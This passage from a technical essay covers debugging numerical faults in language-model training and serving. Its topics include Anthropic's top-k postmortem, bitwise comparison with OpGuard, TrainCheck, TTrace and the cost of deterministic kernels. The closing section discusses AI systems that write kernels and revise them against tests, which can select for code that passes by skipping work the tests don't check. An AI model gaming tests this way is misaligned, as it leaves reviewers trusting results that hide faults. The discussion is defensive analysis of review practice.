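Usually, some lower-level details also matter and others do not. *Autonomy generalised* develops Woodward's account to allow for this partial autonomy. In the GPT-2 failure, higher precision for six attention heads in one layer was enough to stabilize training, so the rounding in the other heads could stay coarse. Predicting this failure requires facts from several levels, including the formula for one number in the backward pass, the rounding of one product, and the way the trained model distributes its attention. Woodward expects such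 mixtures in psychology as well, where he thinks facts about neurons often improve explanations based on beliefs and desires.

The ten training failures show that the search for a cause can stop well above the bottom of the stack. Qiu and Yao, for example, explained the GPT-2 divergence without examining any transistors. The failures do not settle the philosophical question of what makes an explanation good, or show how often a coarse description is enough in practice. Engineers investigated most of them because something had gone wrong that the configuration did not explain, and the many runs for which "BF16" was all anyone needed to know left no incident to report.

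## How engineers check a change they do not fully understand

In late August 2025, engineers at Anthropic removed an old workaround from the software that runs its Claude models for users. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the engineers believed they had fixed the problem that made the workaround necessary. They had fixed one problem, but the workaround had also been hiding another. Engineers who change a training stack face the same difficulty as those who changed this serving system, because they rarely know everything that the old code did.

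Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024, when it found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. By August, the engineers had traced this to rounding. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler ran some of the operations in FP32 to save time, so operations that should have identified the same token as most probable did not. In a simplified example, one operation computes the highest probability as 0.401, and another selects tokens that reach this value. In BF16 the top token's probability is 0.4004, so the second operation selects none.

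The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround. This exposed a compiler fault in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens and should make mistakes only about improbable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The failure also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model about ten days after introducing it. Anthropic later switched to an exact top-k.

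The engineers correctly explained the rounding fault but wrongly assumed that their explanation covered everything the workaround did. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the new fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated wrong token. Comparing the approximate operation directly with an exact one, at the batch sizes in use, would have been much more likely to catch it.

### From similar curves to identical bits

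Engineers often check a change to a training stack by running the old and new versions from the same checkpoint on the same data. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three standards for comparing the results: behavioural, numerical and bitwise agreement.

Behavioural agreement means that loss curves or benchmark scores stay statistically similar. Checking for it can take a long time to reveal a bug. In an example from *TTrace*, the loss of a model trained with faulty tensor parallelism took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3 per cent from that of a correct run.

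A numerical agreement check compares the arrays of numbers inside the model and accepts differences below a tolerance. The tolerance is hard to choose because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a token's score but a sign of a serious bug in a normalization constant. If engineers raise the tolerance until ordinary rounding passes, they may also let through a gradient with a few missing rows.

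A bitwise comparison checks whether two arrays have identical bits, so it needs no tolerance. But it fails whenever two correct programs add numbers in a different order. OpGuard, a tool Zhou and colleagues built at ByteDance, therefore removes avoidable differences before comparing arrays. It fixes the random seeds, the data order, the library kernels and the order in which GPUs add up their results. If the comparison starts from a checkpoint, OpGuard also restores the optimizer's state and the position in the data.

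OpGuard does not control the timing of custom kernels. If timing changes such a kernel's output, OpGuard reports the difference as a possible bug. This catches race conditions, but it also flags kernels whose output varies only because the order of addition does.

Bitwise comparison shows where two programs differ, but not which one is right or whether the difference matters. In at least four of the 20 production cases that Zhou and colleagues list, the programs differed because they added numbers in a different order or rounded them at a different point. One team saw its loss drift because two versions of the AdamW optimizer accumulated numbers differently. That difference explains the drift, but neither version is necessarily wrong.

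### Choosing where to compare

A comparison at the end of each training step would show only that something in the step had changed. Comparing the output of every kernel is too detailed, because two correct programs often run different lists of kernels. A compiler may fuse two kernels into one, and a library update may add or remove temporary arrays.

OpGuard compares the inputs and outputs of model-level operators, such as a linear projection, a normalization or an attention block. Any program that implements the model has to produce these arrays, because the next part of the model needs them. Engineers can therefore compare versions that use different schedules, or even different training frameworks, as long as the versions do the same arithmetic from one compared array to the next.

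To find the operators, OpGuard runs both programs for a few steps and records which lines of Python start work on the GPU. It ignores lines inside compilers and vendor libraries and takes the nearest line of the model's own code. It then inserts a small kernel before and after each operator.

Saving all the arrays would make training about 3,000 times slower, so these small kernels compute a fingerprint of 32 bits. They combine the array's 32-bit pieces with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. With pieces of only four bits,

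0110 XOR 0011 XOR 1010 = 1111

If a fault changes the middle piece to 0010, the result is 1110. Changing any single bit changes the fingerprint, however little that bit contributes to the number's value. The chance that a random corruption goes unnoticed is 2⁻³², or about one in four billion.

The fingerprint can miss errors that are not random. Swapping the first two pieces in the example still gives 1111, so the fingerprint can't detect rows in the wrong order. Two identical changes also cancel out, which happened in one of the cases, where a model contained two identical embedding tables. Zhou and colleagues accept these gaps because a stronger fingerprint would take more time, and engineers can rerun a suspicious part of the model with full copies of the arrays.

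### The longest matching prefix

Once both runs have finished, OpGuard pairs up their operators. The two lists may differ in places because one run fused two operations or performed them in another order, so the program leaves some entries unpaired. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the arrays from one run and b₁, b₂, b₃ are their partners from the other, it looks for the largest k such that

a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂, …, aₖ = bₖ

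These first k pairs form the longest matching prefix. Engineers start their search at pair k + 1, since that difference may have caused the later ones. In a mixture-of-experts layer, for example, the runs might match when they send tokens to the experts and when they normalize them, but differ when they combine the experts' outputs. The engineers would then examine the combining operation, even if the loss changed only hundreds of training steps later.

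In all 20 production cases, the operator that OpGuard reported either contained the fault or was the first to use the faulty result. For 11 of these cases, Zhou and colleagues report that engineers had spent from four hours to 14 days without OpGuard. The engineers estimated their time with it at five to 30 minutes, not counting the replay.

The team also weakened parts of OpGuard to see how much each contributes.

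| Change to OpGuard | Cases, out of 20, in which it still found the same operator |
|---|---|
| Only 40 comparison points, placed by hand | 2 |
| Order of addition not fixed, tolerance of 0.00001 | 10 |
| Order of addition not fixed, tolerance of 0.001 | 7 |
| Sum of the numbers in place of XOR | 14 |
| GPUs forced to wait for one another | 16 |

Comparison points placed by hand did worst, which suggests engineers are poor at guessing where a fault will be. The sum missed changes to a single token or bit because rounding can erase them.

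OpGuard found a precise starting point for eight of ten open-source bugs. In one of the other two, a fault in input preparation had altered the data before the first operator the runs shared.

A new model typically produces two to ten false alarms at first, caused by harmless differences such as those in padding that the model never uses. An engineer needs two or three minutes to recognize each one and can then write a one-line rule to ignore it. Zhou and colleagues report no further false alarms after that, although a rule that is too broad could hide a real fault.

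The usual debugging mode slows training by 25 to 44 per cent, and checking every operator slows it by 78 to 94 per cent. A lighter mode, which checks only data sent between machines for signs of defective hardware, slows training by about 1 per cent.

Teams at ByteDance also use OpGuard to decide whether to approve changes, such as new schedules or compiler-generated code, before any problem appears. The published cases provide little evidence of how well this works, because each began with a problem that somebody had already noticed.

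### Checking without a second large run

OpGuard needs two comparable runs, which may take a lot of compute. TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues developed, checks a single run against rules. It infers these rules from small, correct runs by finding relations that always hold and the conditions under which they hold. The BLOOM bug broke the rule that copies of a weight must be equal across GPUs unless tensor parallelism splits that weight.

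Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them. Engineers can notice a broken rule within a step or so, long before the loss changes. But Zhou and colleagues point out that such tools detect a problem without diagnosing its cause. Rules drawn from a small run also can't cover anything that happens only in large ones. A slightly biased rounding step, like the one in GPT-2's attention, may not break any simple relation between weights.

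*TTrace* describes a tool that compares a parallel program with a trusted single-GPU version, which is less likely to contain mistakes because it doesn't divide the model. Both programs start with the same weights and data, and one training step is enough for a comparison. The user describes how the parallel program splits each array so that the tool can put the pieces back together.

The two programs add numbers in different orders, so the tool needs a tolerance, which it measures for each array. It runs the trusted version twice, the second time with the input changed by about as much as rounding would change it. For an array A from the first run and its counterpart B from the second, it computes the relative difference

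‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ measures the size of A in the same way as the gradient norm. If the small change at the input alters a layer's output by 1 per cent, a difference of about 1 per cent between the parallel and trusted programs is no cause for concern, while one of 20 per cent probably indicates a bug.

An error in an early layer changes the results of every later one. To find the source, the tool repeats the comparison but gives each part of the model fresh, identical inputs in both programs. For the slow-to-appear bug with the 3 per cent loss difference, this traced the error to the word embedding, where tensor parallelism had selected the wrong rows.

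The developers report that the tool detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on their 20 production cases, it flagged 11. It missed very small corruptions and intermittent races, and its reports covered an average of about seven parts of the model and 46 kernels. Zhou and colleagues were testing a competing tool outside the conditions it was built for, since only four of the 20 cases had a version that could run on one GPU. But the misses follow from the method, because a tolerance that accepts rounding will also accept a fault of the same size.

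### What determinism costs

Bitwise comparisons require a deterministic stack. Zheng and colleagues report that determinism changed the time per training step at ByteDance by less than 0.01 per cent and reduced debugging time by 70 per cent.

Other papers report much larger slowdowns from deterministic execution. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured FlashAttention-3's backward pass on H800 GPUs and found that deterministic mode reduced throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. *FoldAttention* (2026) cites a reduction of up to 25 per cent for its successor, FlashAttention-4. For serving, *LLM-42* (2026) reports that deterministic mode lowers the SGLang inference engine's throughput by 24 to 36 per cent.

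The 37.9 per cent loss of speed is the worst case for one kernel, not for a whole training step. That kernel would take 1/(1 − 0.379), or about 1.61, times as long. If it normally took a tenth of the step, the whole step would take about 6 per cent longer.

Most other operations lose little, because with large training batches each core can usually complete its sums on its own. The backward pass of attention is harder because many cores contribute to the gradient of the same query. To fix the order of addition, the kernel makes each core wait for its turn. Qiang and colleagues reduce the waiting by changing the order in which the cores work through the queries. With three cores and three blocks of queries, the schedule for attention over a whole text is:

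| Core | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
| 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 0 |
| 2 | Block 2 | Block 0 | Block 1 |

No two cores work on the same block at the same time, and they add to each block in a fixed order. Block 0, for example, receives its contributions from core 0, then core 2, then core 1. Language models need variants of this schedule because their tokens attend only to earlier ones.

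The new schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 28 per cent faster than FlashAttention-3's version. For a whole transformer layer, the average gain was about 5 per cent. With the longest texts and full attention, however, the new schedule was slightly slower than the old one because the cores spent so much time signalling to one another.

ByteDance's reported slowdown of 0.01 per cent from deterministic training can't apply to every stack. With FlashAttention-3's worst-case penalty for determinism, a step would slow by that amount only if attention's backward pass took about a six-thousandth of the step's time. Zheng and colleagues wrote their own deterministic kernels where the standard ones depended on timing, so the small slowdown probably reflects engineering work that another team would have to repeat. Gensyn's fully deterministic OPEN-1B run was about five times slower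 than ordinary PyTorch.

Small errors are hard to detect when repeating the same computation gives slightly different results. When Qiang and colleagues repeated the same backward pass ten times with the ordinary kernel, the largest difference in a gradient entry averaged about 0.0002 to 0.0005, so a fault of that size would look like normal variation. With the deterministic kernel, the difference was zero.

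### Errors that a comparison cannot reveal

Bitwise agreement shows that a change preserved the old behaviour, including any mistakes in it. If both versions use a kernel that rounds wrongly in the same way every time, their outputs will match. The faulty gradients in FlashAttention-3 and the sums in the 14-bit adders of Hopper GPUs could both pass such a test.

A higher-precision reference can expose a shared error, but only on inputs that trigger it. FlashAttention-3's large errors, for example, appeared only with the extreme keys of the failed run. Tests at the wrong batch size would also have missed Anthropic's top-k fault. An engineer who knows how a fault works can construct the right input. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a constant to every key, but their knowledge of the fault came from investigating the failure.

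Engineers may not be able to use a bitwise test for the changes they most want to make. A faster kernel often gains its speed by adding numbers in a different order or using a lower precision, and both change the bits. Engineers then have to check that the results agree within a tolerance. Such a check can miss a fault like the one in the GPT-2 failure, where each rounding error in attention was of ordinary size and did harm only because so many had the same sign. A test that averaged the signed errors over many steps could have detected the bias, but one that checked only their size would not have.

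The length of a test limits what it can rule out. Suppose a fault affects each step independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no mismatch in 1,000 steps is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is still 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 330. A clean test of 1,000 steps therefore can't confidently exclude a fault that would occur about 240 times in a run as long as OPEN-1B's. It says even less about a fault that begins only when the weights have changed, as in the FP8 run that failed after 200 billion tokens.

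### Can tests replace a reviewer's understanding?

An AI system can write a kernel, run the tests and revise its code many times before a person reads any of it. A reviewer then has to decide whether passing the tests is enough.

There is a good case that engineers can check a change without fully understanding it. They already depend on compilers and vendor libraries whose code they have never read, and human review also misses faults. The race in PyTorch's embedding kernel remained in open-source code for seven years, and OpGuard located it by comparing bits, without needing an explanation of how the kernel works. Such a comparison works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. If a change should leave every bit the same, matching results on the real workload are probably better evidence than a reviewer's opinion that the code looks correct.

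One objection to relying on tests is that choosing them requires some understanding of what could go wrong. Suppose an AI system added the shortcut for δ from the GPT-2 failure to ordinary attention. A reviewer who knew about the rounding bias would ask for tests on inputs with tied scores and values of the same sign, but one who relied on tests with random inputs would probably approve the change.

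Automatic revision can make this problem worse. If a system tries hundreds of kernels and keeps the fastest that passes, it also selects for kernels that are fast because they skip work the tests don't check. For instance, a kernel that omits a correction needed only for extreme scores would be faster but wrong, and further search against the same tests would not remove the error. People who optimize code by hand can make the same mistake, but they usually try far fewer versions.

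Hiding some test inputs from the system helps catch code that only fits the known cases. Inputs recorded late in real training runs help more, because they include values that random data rarely contain. Neither method tests conditions that have not yet occurred in any run, and a new kernel can itself lead training into such a condition, as FlashAttention-3 did. To review such a change, an engineer needs to know at least which numbers the new code rounds, what it assumes about its inputs, and which signals during training would show that those assumptions no longer hold.
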